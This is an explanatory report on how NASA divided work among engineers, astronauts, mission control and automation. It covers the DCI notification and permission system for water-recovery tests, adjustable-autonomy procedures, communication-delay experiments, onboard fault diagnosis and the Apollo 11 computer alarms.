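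The planner also had to track whether people had finished their tasks. The best evidence was equipment readings showing the effects of the work. Failing that, Ariel could use records of work done through a computer, or the person's arrival at the right place. The weakest evidence was that the scheduled time had passed and the person had seen the task on the schedule. This was enough for a meeting but not for a repair. Schreckenghost and colleagues were also developing a way for users to correct Ariel if it wrongly marked a task as finished.

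Always asking the Prime first wasted time when the Prime was unreachable. The developers later considered assigning each repair to whoever was available when the failure occurred. This could avoid the delay, but it would rely more on Ariel's imperfect information about where people were.

### Why personal preferences came second

Engineers could add their own notification preferences, but these could not override the organization's rules. DCI's rules encoded the kind of protocols that human spaceflight crews and controllers already learn in training, which specify who must tell whom about what. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson therefore wanted the organization in charge of the team to manage the rules. For astronauts, that would be the Crew Office.

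Under DCI's policy, the Prime could ask for extra notices but could not suppress a required one, so one person's preference could not change the protection that the whole team relied on. Without that rule, a Prime who disliked being woken could turn off all pages between midnight and 6 a.m. If the control software then stopped at 1 a.m., the other engineers might assume that the Prime was dealing with it.

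The drawback is that people can't protect themselves from badly chosen rules. If the organization requires too many pages, an engineer may start ignoring the pager, which no software policy can prevent. The 2002 article noted this danger and recommended taking people's current tasks and preferences into account where possible. DCI's design included a service to judge when and how intrusively to interrupt someone, but the developers had not yet built it into the prototype that Martin and colleagues described.

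### Turning chains of events into summaries

An engineer who answers an alarm also needs to know what led up to it, and the current readings may no longer show it. DCI used pattern-recognition software from the company I/NET to record complicated situations as they developed. In *Complex Event Pattern Recognition for Long-Term System Monitoring*, Fitzgerald, Firby and Phillips describe the software's patterns as hierarchical, with small events combining into larger ones.

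For example, the software reported a single event, "startup," when it detected three changes in order in the post-processor, the last stage of the water recovery system: the air and water flows changed, an ultraviolet lamp came on, and the incoming airflow rose. It recognized that the post-processor had gone into a safe state when the flows halted, then the lamps were confirmed off, and then either airflow or water pressure dropped.

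The post-processor went into this state on November 17, 2004. An engineer who opened the summary would first see the three main steps. Expanding them showed that all three lamps were off and that the water pressure had fallen first. A graph of the readings showed the airflow falling about seven minutes later. The display used black for events that had occurred and gray for other possible events. This reminded engineers how the system could behave, which helps people who are out of practice.

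DCI also summarized each day's performance, including power use, the condition of the ion exchange beds and the range of organic carbon in the water. These figures could reveal the kind of gradual wear that had taken months to recognize during the earlier water test.

Experts had to define the patterns in advance, so DCI could not summarize a failure that nobody had foreseen. An engineer who had lost touch with the system would need the most help with such a failure, but would have only the readings and a chronological list of notices to work from. The developers designed a service that would let engineers define temporary patterns during an unusual situation, but they had not built it by the time of the prototype.

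### Several people giving commands

A repair could interfere with a colleague's work or with 3T's actions. During the water test, engineers had kept each other informed by phone and e-mail. *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) describes a more formal method, in which an engineer asked DCI for permission to do a particular job. The four jobs covered were manually stripping biofilm from the biological processor's tubes, cleaning the reverse osmosis membranes, replacing those membranes, and calibrating the biological processor's pressure sensors.

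A request went through these steps:

1. DCI worked out which subsystems the job would affect. It also compared the current settings of eight valves and ten pumps with the settings the job required.
2. A central program checked whether anyone else held a conflicting permission.
3. If it granted the request and the engineer wanted to proceed, 3T changed the equipment's settings and suspended any automatic responses that would interfere. It asked the engineer to make changes that it could not make itself, and waited for confirmation.
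4. DCI told the engineer that the system was ready. When the job was done, the engineer released the permission.

Permission covered either one of the four subsystems or the whole water system. DCI granted it for a part only if nobody else held permission for that part, anything inside it, or anything that contained it. An engineer with permission for the reverse osmosis unit blocked requests for that unit and for the whole system, but not for the biological processor. A job that affected more than one subsystem required permission for all of them. Replacing the membranes was such a job because the neighboring subsystems had to go into standby.

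This rule could block jobs that would have been safe together. But two jobs with compatible valve settings at the start can still interfere later, and DCI's models were not detailed enough to predict this. Martin and colleagues reported that the caution had not been a disadvantage in the few situations they had considered.

People working alongside the automation had less complete protection. 3T could suspend its automatic shutdowns while someone cleaned a tube, but it did not yet request permission for its own work, so a person might unknowingly interfere with a critical automatic operation. In *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues had also proposed an assistant that would detect when a crew member had done something that could harm the environment.

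DCI couldn't enforce a refusal, since anyone could walk up to the equipment and turn off a pump. Engineers still had good reason to request permission, because DCI warned them of conflicts and helped prepare the equipment. Strict enforcement would also have been dangerous, since a minor maintenance job could have blocked an emergency repair. The developers' 2004 papers differ on whether a user could formally override a refusal. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe the override as an existing feature, while Martin and colleagues were still working on it. DCI told a refused user which permissions and settings conflicted with the request, and the user could then ask a colleague to release a permission or go ahead by hand.

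### The ground test

On January 28, 2004, the control engineers began using DCI to supervise a test of the post-processor. The test compared different materials for the ion exchange beds and lasted until January 2005. The first seven runs took between 8 and 72 hours each. The engineers used DCI's notification, scheduling, location tracking and event summaries. The published descriptions of the test do not list command authorization among the services used, so the test provides little evidence about that part of DCI.

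The control system reported three losses of communication in roughly the first three months. Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues (2004), in *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems*, give the details:

- The first came at 5:30 a.m. on the opening day. The Prime's pager had a dead battery, and nobody else had a pager. The Prime did not learn of the failure until he arrived at work at 9:00.
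- The other two, on February 25 and April 7, were false alarms. The Coordinator could set off this alarm by accident while working on the control system.

The engineers dealt with the false alarms by having the Prime check DCI's display of everyone's location before leaving for the laboratory. If the Coordinator was already in the laboratory, the Prime called to ask what was happening, because a real failure could also occur while the Coordinator was there. The developers credited DCI with helping to distinguish false alarms from real ones, but people made the judgment, using its display only as a clue.

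The developers also staged two failures. On March 2, the engineers knew exactly when the failure would come, and the exercise showed that the planner had not allowed enough time for travel to the laboratory. On March 4, the engineers had no warning, and the developers chose a time when the Prime was in an important meeting and the Backup was in a meeting off site. The team still solved the problem in about an hour, although the pager messages were hard to understand without the information on DCI's screens.

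### From 10 hours to under one?

In the abstract of *Multi-Agent System for Managing Human Activities in Space Operations*, Schreckenghost and Bonasso (2006) report that DCI ran around the clock for 20 months and reduced the engineers' response time "from up to 10 hours in previous tests to under an hour."

The abstract does not define response time, which could end when an engineer reads the notice, reaches the laboratory or finishes the repair. These times can differ widely, since travel took up to half the time needed for some tasks. The abstract also omits the number of failures and whether the response took less than an hour every time or only typically. In 2004 the developers had called their evidence that automatic task assignment saved time compared with phone calls "anecdotal."

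It is also unclear whether the 10-hour figure describes delays before DCI. In their 2005 paper, Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson report delays of up to 10 hours while the engineers were using DCI, caused by people forgetting their pagers, leaving them off or not replacing the batteries. Delays before DCI may have been just as long. But the engineers also called each run of the post-processor a "test," so the "previous tests" may include early runs with DCI. In that case, the comparison would mainly show the benefit of fixing the pager problems.

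Even if the figure comes from before DCI, it is a worst case. In earlier tests, the Prime tried to check the system about every four hours during the day. A failure at a random moment between checks would have gone unnoticed for two hours on average, though longer at night. Comparing the longest delay before DCI with a typical delay afterward would exaggerate the improvement.

The team also had only one subsystem to supervise, instead of the four in the earlier test, and had gained secure access to DCI from home and, eventually, a pager for every engineer. Much of the improvement could have come from having any automatic alarm. To find out what the roles, schedules and personal assistants added, the developers would have needed to compare DCI with a simple program that paged each engineer in turn until someone answered.

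DCI still plausibly shortened the worst delays, but the evidence is too limited to show a tenfold improvement. Under the old arrangement, no automatic system alerted the on-call engineer to a failure at night. In the staged failure on March 4, a notice led to a repair in about an hour, even under difficult conditions.

### When the notifying software fails

On the first day, staff who reached the laboratory before 9:00 noticed the failure but didn't call the Prime. They assumed that DCI had already paged him, but his pager was dead. Without DCI, they would have had more reason to phone him.

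The developers gave all the control engineers pagers, sent critical notices through more than one medium, and reminded the staff to call even if DCI had sent a page. They also began work on letting engineers accept or refuse a task by pager when they could not get to a computer. People who needed a pager only for rare alarms still forgot to carry it or turn it on. By 2005 the developers planned to try cell phones, which people would be more likely to carry because they had other uses for them.

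At first, a failure of the server that supplied data from 3T could bring down every DCI process running in the same Java environment. The developers changed the code so that the other processes would survive. They also limited the number of stored notices to save memory, and restarted DCI periodically to clear its buffers. From June 2004 to January 2005, they restarted it every 11 days on average, and each restart usually took less than 10 minutes. The restarts made DCI unavailable less than 0.1 percent of the time, and users received a warning beforehand.

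If DCI crashed unexpectedly, it would not warn the engineers. They had stopped making regular checks and relied on DCI to contact them, so they could not tell from silence whether the water system was healthy or DCI was down. Deep Space 1's beacon avoided this ambiguity because it also sent a tone when all was well.

DCI could also work as designed and still send unneeded notices or omit important ones. The developers had to adjust the notification rules before notices reliably reached the right people. They revised the event patterns throughout the year as the test changed and as engineers asked for different information, and they fixed bugs in the detection software. Missing notices are harder to catch than unneeded ones because engineers may never know they should have received them.

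A missed notice usually cost time rather than equipment, because 3T's own safeguards, such as the watchdog timers, did not depend on DCI.

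## Moving decisions from mission control to crews and onboard software

The engineers who supervised the water system could drive to the laboratory when something failed. Mission control can talk to astronauts on the International Space Station and operate much of their equipment almost without delay, but a crew near Mars might wait 40 minutes for an answer. NASA has therefore tested which decisions mission control could hand over to astronauts or onboard software, first in a mock habitat on the ground and then with some fairly minor equipment on the station.

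### What mission control does for a station crew

People on the ground make most of the decisions for station crews, who do the hands-on work. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* describes a large team of specialists that commands the vehicle, solves safety-critical problems and guides the crew through complex operations. Planners on the ground work with NASA's international partners to write the astronauts' daily schedules, according to *Utilization of the International Space Station for Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test (CAST)* (2018).

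Even small jobs depend on mission control. Astronauts test their drinking water with the Total Organic Carbon Analyzer, but controllers decide when to run the test, look for trends in the results, check the instrument's health and diagnose its faults, according to Frank, Iverson and colleagues in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*. Controllers also maintain the crew's laptops. Stetson, Haddock and colleagues report in *AMO EXPRESS* that turning on one rack of scientific equipment takes three controllers, 57 commands and 276 telemetry checks.

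This arrangement allows for a smaller crew and a simpler, lighter vehicle, but it makes the crew dependent on the ground. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues point out in *Extreme Problem Solving* that controllers often use data that astronauts cannot see on board, and that training encourages astronauts to follow procedures from the ground exactly, which prepares them poorly for diagnosing a failure alone.

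A delay of several minutes affects some of these tasks much more than others. Controllers can still plan next week's water test or study a month of readings. But they can no longer stop an astronaut from opening the wrong valve, because the mistake is minutes old when they see it. They also cannot help with a failure that does its damage before a signal can travel to Earth and back. Jobs that require the crew to stop and ask a question take longer.

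### Procedures with a setting for each step

Both crews and controllers work from written procedures, so NASA engineers looked for a way to automate them step by step. On the station, a person reads each instruction on one display and uses others to check measurements and send commands. In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues describe an electronic format that includes what software would need to do the same work: the exact command or measurement for each instruction, the conditions required beforehand, and the effects that should follow. Written procedures often left out the required conditions because people learned them in training.

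A procedure's author marks each action as manual, automated or mixed. An action may have to stay manual because no sensor can confirm its effect or a flight rule requires human approval. For a mixed action, the author supplies both a manual and an automated method, and the user chooses between them before starting the procedure. The user can choose one setting for the whole procedure or different settings for individual steps and instructions.

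The engineers tried this on a simulated space station in which a switch had tripped, cutting power to everything connected to it. The procedure finds the cause and closes the switch again if that is safe. The table shows how a step such as closing the switch would work at each setting.

| Setting | Who starts the step | Who sends the command | Who confirms the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person, when the software prompts them | The person, on the ordinary displays | The person reports that the step is done |
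| Consent | The software, after a person approves | The software | The software checks the telemetry |
| Automated | The software, as soon as the conditions hold | The software | The software checks the telemetry |

After a manual step, the software resumes control when the person reports that the work is done. If a person refuses consent, the software exits the procedure, which also cancels any later steps the user had set to run automatically. Someone then has to finish the work another way. By contrast, the "Purge By Staff" button in the water recovery test suspended only one automatic response and left the rest of the controller running.

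The engineers ran the procedure once with every step manual and once with eight of the 16 steps automated. The second run seemed faster, mostly because nobody had to find the right display before checking a measurement, but Schreckenghost and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. A more certain advantage is that engineers can certify the manual and automated methods together, so users can later raise the level of automation without another costly certification.

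An earlier demonstration split fault recovery in a life-support system between software and a person, depending on the device. In *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed*, Malin and Schreckenghost (2001) connected the 3T control software to Livingstone, the diagnosis program from Remote Agent, and used them to run a simulated air system. When an air blower stopped unexpectedly, 3T's sequencer turned it back on. When a heat exchanger stopped, Livingstone diagnosed the fault from the temperatures, and the sequencer prompted a person to restart the exchanger. Normal control resumed once Livingstone notified the sequencer that the fault was gone. The person could follow events as they happened or read about them afterward.

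### A five-minute delay in a mock habitat

In May and June 2012, NASA tested how crews and controllers would cope with delayed communication. Four crews of four worked in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock spacecraft at Johnson Space Center, and eight controllers supported them from the mission control building. Each commander had flown in space, and the other crew members were experienced trainers and flight controllers. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, analyzes 20 runs of a two-hour schedule, half with a one-way delay of 50 seconds and half with 300 seconds.

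The schedule contained 12 activities, such as transferring water to a tank for plants and inspecting the outside of the habitat with a robotic camera. Some needed a decision from the ground. For example, the crew had to photograph an exercise machine that had been making a grinding noise and then wait for permission to use it. In two of every five runs, the organizers made a water valve and a power converter fail. In another two, a crew member acted out a medical emergency.

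Each crew first worked much as station crews do, with voice communication, static documents and simple alarms for out-of-limit readings. The crews later repeated the same combinations of delay and scenario with better tools. They could exchange text messages with the ground, and their electronic procedures showed the current step to both crew and controllers. A program called the Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS) diagnosed faults and recommended procedures.

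Participants rated their workload from 1 to 10, with 3 or below counting as satisfactory.

| Measure | Effect of the longer delay | Effect of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Activities completed | About one fewer per run | No clear difference |
| Crew workload | Rose from 3.25 to 4.1 without the tools; no significant change with them | No significant difference overall |
| Workload of the four busiest controllers | Higher, but statistically borderline | Lower, but statistically borderline |
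| Difficulty of coordination | Higher | Lower |
| Time spent talking | No apparent difference | Less |

The small effect on completed activities surprised the researchers. With a 300-second delay each way, a two-hour schedule has room for at most 12 questions and answers in a row. But the crews did most of the work themselves and started other tasks while they waited. Still, one crew member commented that it was hard to keep their place in a procedure, and another that they had to write everything down in case the ground asked for it again several minutes later.

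Text messages helped because people could reread them. Controllers could also follow the crew's progress through a procedure without asking. But some controllers found the extra information gave them more to monitor, which may explain why their workload still rose with the delay despite the tools.

The crews always did the runs without the tools before the runs with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement in coordination. It is a less obvious explanation for why crew workload no longer rose with the delay. The experiment is also weak evidence about safety, because Frank and colleagues do not report how many errors the crews made. A crew could have completed nearly as many activities but made more mistakes.

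The team had also tried delays of 1.2 and 5 seconds, but differences in training made those results hard to compare. Astronaut Rex Walheim, one of the commanders, wrote in NASA's *The Planning Science behind The Autonomous Mission Operations Research Project* (2012) that a five-second delay "doesn't impact ops much."

A longer delay had a much larger effect on mission controllers in a 21-day simulated mission. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) reports that they completed all their tasks with real-time communication but only 16.7 percent with a delay of 20 minutes each way. The study was exploratory, and that percentage could mean one task out of six. It measured the controllers' work, while the 2012 experiment counted what the crews finished. The two results suggest that a crew with its own instructions and tools can keep working through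 a delay, but that controllers may have trouble doing their part at all.

### Diagnosing faults in the habitat

An ordinary alarm tells the crew that a reading is outside its limits. One failed power supply can set off many such alarms, because everything connected to it stops working, including some of the sensors that would help to explain the problem. Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues, in *A system for fault management and fault consequences analysis*, explain how ACAWS works back from the alarms to the cause:

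1. It turns the readings into a set of tests that each pass or fail.
2. It compares the results with a table, generated from a model of the equipment, that links each possible failure to the tests that would detect it.
3. If several failures fit, it lists them and suggests something for a person to check.
4. It uses the person's answer to shorten the list, and repeats this until one cause remains or it has no more checks to suggest.
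5. Once it has identified the cause, it recommends a procedure to restore or work around the failed part.

ACAWS also distinguishes between equipment that has failed and equipment that has only lost something it needs, such as power. The crew can use the same function to see what would happen if a particular part failed, either to train or to prepare for such a failure. A separate program learns the equipment's normal behavior from past data and flags unusual combinations of readings, even if it cannot identify the cause.

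NASA evaluated ACAWS in the habitat three times. Three flight controllers tried it in September 2011 and gave favorable opinions. In the 2012 delay experiment, one crew member finished the procedure ACAWS recommended before the ground confirmed that it was the right one.

In the third evaluation, in September 2012, four people, including one active astronaut, lived in the habitat for ten days. The engineers simulated a failure in one of four power connections. Some of the sensors that lost power measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and the test rules required the crew to restore them within 10 minutes. After ACAWS diagnosed the failure, another program helped switch to a backup power source in one of three ways. The crew could do all the work from a procedure, or they could monitor the procedure and confirm that the software should make the switch. In the fully automated mode, the software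 made the switch on its own and notified the crew afterward.

If signals took five minutes each way, an instant reply from mission control would arrive just as the 10-minute limit ran out, and any discussion on the ground would make it late. The crew or the software would therefore have to make the decision. Full automation is reasonable for a switch to a backup source, which the crew can later reverse, but someone repairing the wiring at the time might not get a chance to object.

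Colombano and colleagues give no times or error rates for the three modes, so it is unclear how much the automation helped. The engineers had also chosen failures that their model covered. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how ACAWS would handle a failure outside the model, which is when a crew would most need the experts on the ground.

### Handing over a water analyzer

A seven-month experiment on the station, under way in January 2015, provided some evidence on unforeseen failures. Astronauts took over managing the water analyzer and their laptops. They used new software to recommend future tests, judge the results and decide what to do about faults. If they had a question about the analyzer, they had to consult the software before calling the ground.

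The crews used the software in 22 sessions, and the work took them at most 10 minutes a week. They judged the analyzer's performance 15 times and were right 14 times. Something was wrong in four of those cases, and their one mistake was to judge one of the four normal. Someone who always answered "normal" would have been right 11 times, so the three problems the crews recognized are better evidence of their ability than the overall score.

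The first time the crew used the software to assess a water sample from a bag, the analyzer had stopped early. The software suggested that the bag held too little water. The astronaut checked the bag, found it empty, and told mission control the correct next step. Frank and colleagues report that earlier failures of this kind had taken several rounds of questions between the crew and the ground to resolve. With a long communication delay, each round would have added many minutes.

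Two programs in the software looked for problems with the analyzer in 59 water tests. One had learned the instrument's normal behavior from past data. Its results matched the experts' judgments on 52 tests, but it flagged five that they considered acceptable and missed two in which the analyzer had stopped early. The other program used a model of known faults, and it detected every fault without a false alarm. Its reported score for diagnosis was 57 out of 59, but only four tests involved a fault, and it identified the cause of just two. The other two causes were not in its model. In one of those tests, a buffer container was bad, but the program diagnosed an empty sample bag, even though the test did not use a bag. The crew recognized that something was wrong, but recommended the same unhelpful response as the software, checking for leaks. In the other test, a failure elsewhere had warmed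 the whole cabin and caused the analyzer to overheat, but the program attributed the problem to the analyzer's cooling unit.

A controller with data from the rest of the station could have connected the hot cabin to the hot instrument. The crew's software couldn't easily access the cabin temperature. Engineers could add that measurement, but they can't anticipate every outside condition that might disturb an instrument. The analyzer is also a small part of the station, which has tens of thousands of possible faults and responses.

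Ground controllers kept much of their authority during the experiment. They went on making their own requests for future tests, and researchers compared the crew's recommendations with those requests. Communication was not delayed, and controllers could consult the same software. The experiment is good evidence that astronauts with little time and the right information can make routine decisions about an instrument. It doesn't show how well they would do if nobody on the ground could correct a wrong diagnosis.

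### Turning on a rack with one command

Turning on one of the station's equipment racks takes more commands than an astronaut would want to send. The engineers were thinking of a medical emergency on a distant mission, when a crew might need to start up a medical facility without waiting for Earth. For a scientific rack, they wrote automatic sequences that copied the work of the three controllers. Each sequence checks the equipment before and after sending a command, so the operator has to follow only 23 items of summary information instead of making all the checks.

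The sequences run in a fixed order, and each must report success before the next one starts. According to Stetson and colleagues, if a person can correct a problem, such as a switch in the wrong position, the sequence displays what to do and waits up to 10 minutes for the correction. If someone makes it, the sequence continues by itself. Otherwise, it reports a failure and ends. If the sequence was not programmed to wait for a particular fault, a controller can take over, fix the fault and restart the sequence that was running.

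Ten minutes is plenty of time for a nearby astronaut or a controller with a direct link, but a controller whose radio signals take more than five minutes each way could not respond in time. The same sequence would then need either a longer limit or a crew with the authority to act on the message.

In the first demonstration, in November 2014, a ground controller turned the rack on twice, once by starting each sequence separately and once with a single command that ran them all. In the step-by-step run, a check on the cooling water stopped the last sequence even though the readings were acceptable. The controller reviewed them and let the sequence continue. The laptop in the rack did not start either time, and the engineers thought the command might have come too soon after the rack's computer started. These problems were minor, but the halted sequence shows that a crew would need enough information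 to recognize when a safety check was wrong.

Stetson and colleagues write that long gaps between status reports on the display sometimes left the person watching unsure what the software was doing. They wanted to find out how much detail astronauts would need during normal operation and how much more should be available on request after a failure.

Getting permission took much longer than the demonstration. The project took 22 months from first proposal to operation, including development, testing and approval by a long series of boards. The engineers did not request commands to remove certain protective locks on the power supply, because they did not expect the safety reviewers to agree. The boards had good reason to be careful with software that could control the station's power and cooling. Because they had to approve each new sequence and its software changes, moving a large part of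 mission control's work on board this way would take many years.

A second demonstration was meant to show that astronauts could start and monitor the process themselves. *AMO-EXPRESS-2.5* (Allen, Elkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a third demonstration, which NASA planned for late that year. Astronauts would choose when to turn on a simulated rack and then deal with simulated faults, with controllers on hand only to make sure the demonstration ran smoothly. The scheduling software would reject any time that conflicted with a time-critical activity but only warn about less important conflicts. Controllers would still choose the day in advance, load the software and open the data connection.

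Researchers have continued to study how much scheduling a crew can do. *Analog Astronaut Self-Scheduling in NASA's HERA Campaign 7* (2025) describes research on software that marks "No-Go Zones" in the schedule. The research took place in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat for simulated missions. Crews in the HI-SEAS habitat had already worked under near-full autonomy with a 20-minute delay, according to HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy*. Scheduling is relatively safe to hand over to crews because an astronaut who picks a poor time for a task can usually move it.

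### An assistant for life-support faults

Other researchers have built Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant for the harder job of handling life-support emergencies. It helps astronauts detect, diagnose and resolve faults in a spacecraft's environmental control and life-support system. *Experimental Design & Pilot Testing for ECLSS Anomaly Resolution* (2021) reports a preliminary experiment in which five people handled faults in a NASA simulator with and without the assistant.

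The participants performed better and had a lower mental workload when they used Daphne-AT. They also trusted it, and some aspects of their situational awareness improved. Each participant worked both with and without Daphne-AT, which reduces the effect of differences in ability, an important concern in such a small group. But five people are too few to establish how large the benefit is, or whether it would last through months of isolation and fatigue. The researchers planned further tests in HERA during four 45-day simulated missions.

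On the station, the crew repeated the software's mistaken recommendation about the analyzer, and such errors could be harder to catch if people trust the assistant more. A good test would therefore include faults that the assistant misdiagnoses and measure how often users notice. ACAWS has a partial safeguard. When it cannot tell possible causes apart, it lists them and prompts the user to look for more evidence.

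### Who should have the authority

The main argument for giving crews more authority is that they are on site, where they can look into a sample bag or listen to a pump and act before a message has reached Earth. *Promoting Astronaut Autonomy in Human Spaceflight Missions*, a paper from NASA Ames, adds that a distant crew will have limited bandwidth and periods with no communication.

The argument for keeping decisions in mission control is that its staff know far more than a crew can. McTigue and colleagues calculate that more than 80 specialists in 22 disciplines, with over 600 years of combined experience, are ready to respond to a problem on the space station. A Mars crew would probably have about four people. Software can monitor data and find patterns for them, but McTigue and colleagues doubted that artificial intelligence could reproduce the specialists' experience on board. Their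 paper predates the far more capable AI models of recent years, so their low opinion of AI as a problem-solver is out of date. Some of their argument still holds, because even a very capable model would need the equipment data and practical knowledge that controllers now keep on the ground, much of it unwritten.

A long mission will probably have few urgent failures, but its crew has to expect some. McTigue and colleagues count 67 high-priority problems on the station from 2002 to 2019. Of these, 18 involved the vehicle's own systems and needed urgent diagnosis, an average of one a year. At that rate, a crew on a two- or three-year trip to Mars would face two or three, though a new spacecraft could easily have more.

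The two arguments apply to different kinds of decisions. If a failure can do serious harm before a reply arrives, the crew or the software has to decide, even if mission control knows much more. The specialists' advice is usually worth the delay when the crew can make the equipment safe and wait. Designers of uncrewed probes similarly let fault protection act alone only where help from Earth would come too late.

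NASA's researchers expect the ground to keep an important role even on a Mars mission, although in an emergency its advice will arrive after the crew has had to respond. They expect much less to change for the Artemis missions to the Moon. A round-trip signal could take up to 14 seconds, compared with about three seconds during Apollo, partly because the communication network adds delays. Controllers can still guide most work with that delay, but they may be too late to stop an astronaut from making a wrong move in a fast procedure.

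If authority is divided by urgency, the crew must judge how much time they have. McTigue and colleagues write that astronauts will need to understand how a failure in one system affects the others and how soon, which takes much deeper training than they now receive. They also need practice in making these decisions. A crew that follows instructions from Earth for all its routine work could get out of practice, as could the on-call life-support engineers.

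## Apollo: astronauts and the automatic landing

A radio signal takes about a second and a quarter to travel from the Moon to the Earth, which was too long for mission control to make decisions in the last minutes of an Apollo landing. The final approach and touchdown took less than four minutes. Eppler (2019) points out in *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo* that the commander alone decided during that time whether to land or abort. The lunar module's computer could in principle land without him. In all six landings, between 1969 and 1972, the computer flew most of the descent and the commander took over part of its work shortly before touchdown.

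### The descent programs

The computer worked through a series of numbered programs. The early versions of its software had three for the landing itself.

| Program | Altitude | What the computer did | What the commander did |
|---|---|---|---|
| P63, braking | About 50,000 to 7,400 feet | Controlled the engine and attitude | Monitored the descent |
| P64, approach | Down to about 100 feet if nobody intervened | Flew toward a landing point | Could shift the landing point |
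| P65, automatic landing | The last 100 feet | Stopped any sideways motion and descended at 3 feet per second | Monitored the descent |
| P66, rate of descent | Usually from about 500 feet | Adjusted the thrust and fired the small thrusters | Set the attitude and rate of descent |
| P67, fully manual | An alternative to P65 and P66 | No longer controlled the craft | Worked the throttle and thrusters |

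For most of the braking phase, the craft flew engine first with its windows facing away from the surface, so the crew could not see where they were going. The computer estimated the craft's position by adding up measured accelerations, and the errors grew until radar could correct them. Don Eyles, a programmer at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory who wrote much of the landing software, reports in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004) that the computer could not use the landing radar's readings until the crew and mission control had approved them.

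At the start of P64, the craft pitched forward and the crew saw the landing area for the first time. The computer displayed an angle, which the second astronaut read aloud. The commander looked through a scale etched in his window, and the mark for that angle lined up with the spot where the computer was steering the craft. If he disliked the spot, he could move it by clicking his hand controller. Each click moved the landing point half a degree forward or back, or two degrees to the side.

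The designers had planned for this choice well before the first landing. *A Manually Retargeted Automatic Descent and Landing System for LEM* (Klumpp, 1966) described an approach that kept the landing site in view so that the commander could redirect the craft. This approach used more fuel than the most efficient path, as the later report *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance* acknowledges.

### What "manual" meant

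The commander entered P66 by switching the autopilot from automatic to "attitude hold" and flicking a switch near his left hand. Each further flick changed the rate of descent by one foot per second, and the computer worked out the necessary thrust. The computer rotated the craft when he moved the hand controller and held the new attitude when he let go. Tilting the craft also tilted the engine's thrust, which pushed the craft sideways or forward over the ground.

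P66 lowered the level of autonomy mainly by making the commands simpler. The commander chose a tilt and a speed instead of a destination, but he still did not work the throttle or fire the thrusters himself. Only P67 would have let him do that. According to *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* (Ragsdale, 2019), NASA gave up on using P67 before Apollo 11 because simulations showed that it overloaded the pilot.

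A fault that engineers discovered after Apollo 12 shows how much a "manual" landing depended on code. The software had to allow for the engine's delay in responding to throttle commands, which the specification put at 0.3 seconds. Eyles allowed for only 0.2 seconds because that seemed to be enough in simulations. The true delay was about 0.075 seconds, since engineers had improved the engine without updating the specification. As a result, the thrust swung by about 25 percent while Armstrong and Conrad were landing Apollo 11 and 12. Klumpp later calculated that if the software had used the specified 0.3 seconds, the engine would have swung between minimum and maximum thrust. Eyles believes this would have forced Apollo 11 to abort, though he invites others to check the mathematics.

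### Five alarms on Apollo 11

About five minutes into Apollo 11's descent, on July 20, 1969, Buzz Aldrin had the computer display the difference between its altitude estimate and the radar's. A few seconds later a 1202 alarm appeared, which meant the computer had more tasks than it could finish.

The computer ran one job at a time, in order of priority, and each unfinished job occupied its own block of memory. Every two seconds it began a new round of its main landing job, which updated the craft's position, calculated the steering and thrust, and refreshed the displays. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969) traces the overload to a second radar, which the crew would need to meet the command module after leaving the Moon. With the radar's switch in the position the checklist called for, two electrical signals that should have been in step were not,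 and false readings of the antenna's angles flooded the computer. Two counters each received up to 6,400 pulses a second, and each pulse took 11.7 microseconds to process, so the two used about 15 percent of the computer's time. The laboratory had designed the landing software to tolerate losing about 10 percent of that time.

The computer started new runs of the landing job before earlier ones had finished, and the unfinished copies filled the memory. When no memory block was free for the next job, the computer raised the alarm and restarted its software so quickly that the descent continued without interruption.

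- It kept the latest round of the landing job, including navigation, steering and engine control.
- It dropped the older, unfinished rounds and the altitude comparison that Aldrin had requested.

Programmers had marked beforehand which jobs should survive a restart, mainly with power glitches in mind. The laboratory thought it too dangerous to let the scheduling program choose which jobs to drop, because a low-priority job could still be crucial. The programmers had treated displays requested by the crew as dispensable, but at that moment the crew needed this one to judge whether to trust the radar. Mission control checked the figure and approved the radar data.

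Dropping the display relieved the overload until Aldrin requested it again, which set off a second alarm. During the approach phase, the calculations that let the commander shift the landing point used up the computer's spare time, and there was nothing left to drop. Each restart therefore cleared the backlog without removing its cause, and three more alarms followed within about 40 seconds.

### Who decided to continue

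The decision fell to Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer in Houston, with advice from Jack Garman of NASA and Russ Larson of MIT. Before the flight, the flight director, Gene Kranz, had told his team to learn what every computer alarm meant. They had reviewed the alarms and concluded that a landing could continue after a 1202 alarm unless the alarm came too often or the craft strayed from its path. Bales said "go," Kranz agreed, and Charlie Duke radioed the answer to the crew. Eyles puts the delay between alarm and answer at half a minute, while Eppler gives 16 seconds.

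Nobody in Houston knew the cause. Eyles, who was listening with the other programmers in Cambridge, did not know either. He recalled in a newspaper article 20 years later that his mind had "screamed for an abort" (Eyles 1989). George Silver, an engineer watching at home, remembered seeing the radar fault during earlier tests. He reached Houston the next morning, less than an hour before the crew left the Moon.

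Bales therefore relied on a rule about symptoms, which was sensible because controllers could check the craft's path and engine without knowing what was overloading the computer. After the second alarm, the engine throttled down on time, a good sign that the guidance was working. The three late alarms came close to "too often," but the path stayed normal. But the rule did not cover every danger. Klumpp later found that under some conditions an interrupted round could resume late and send the autopilot a wrong steering command.

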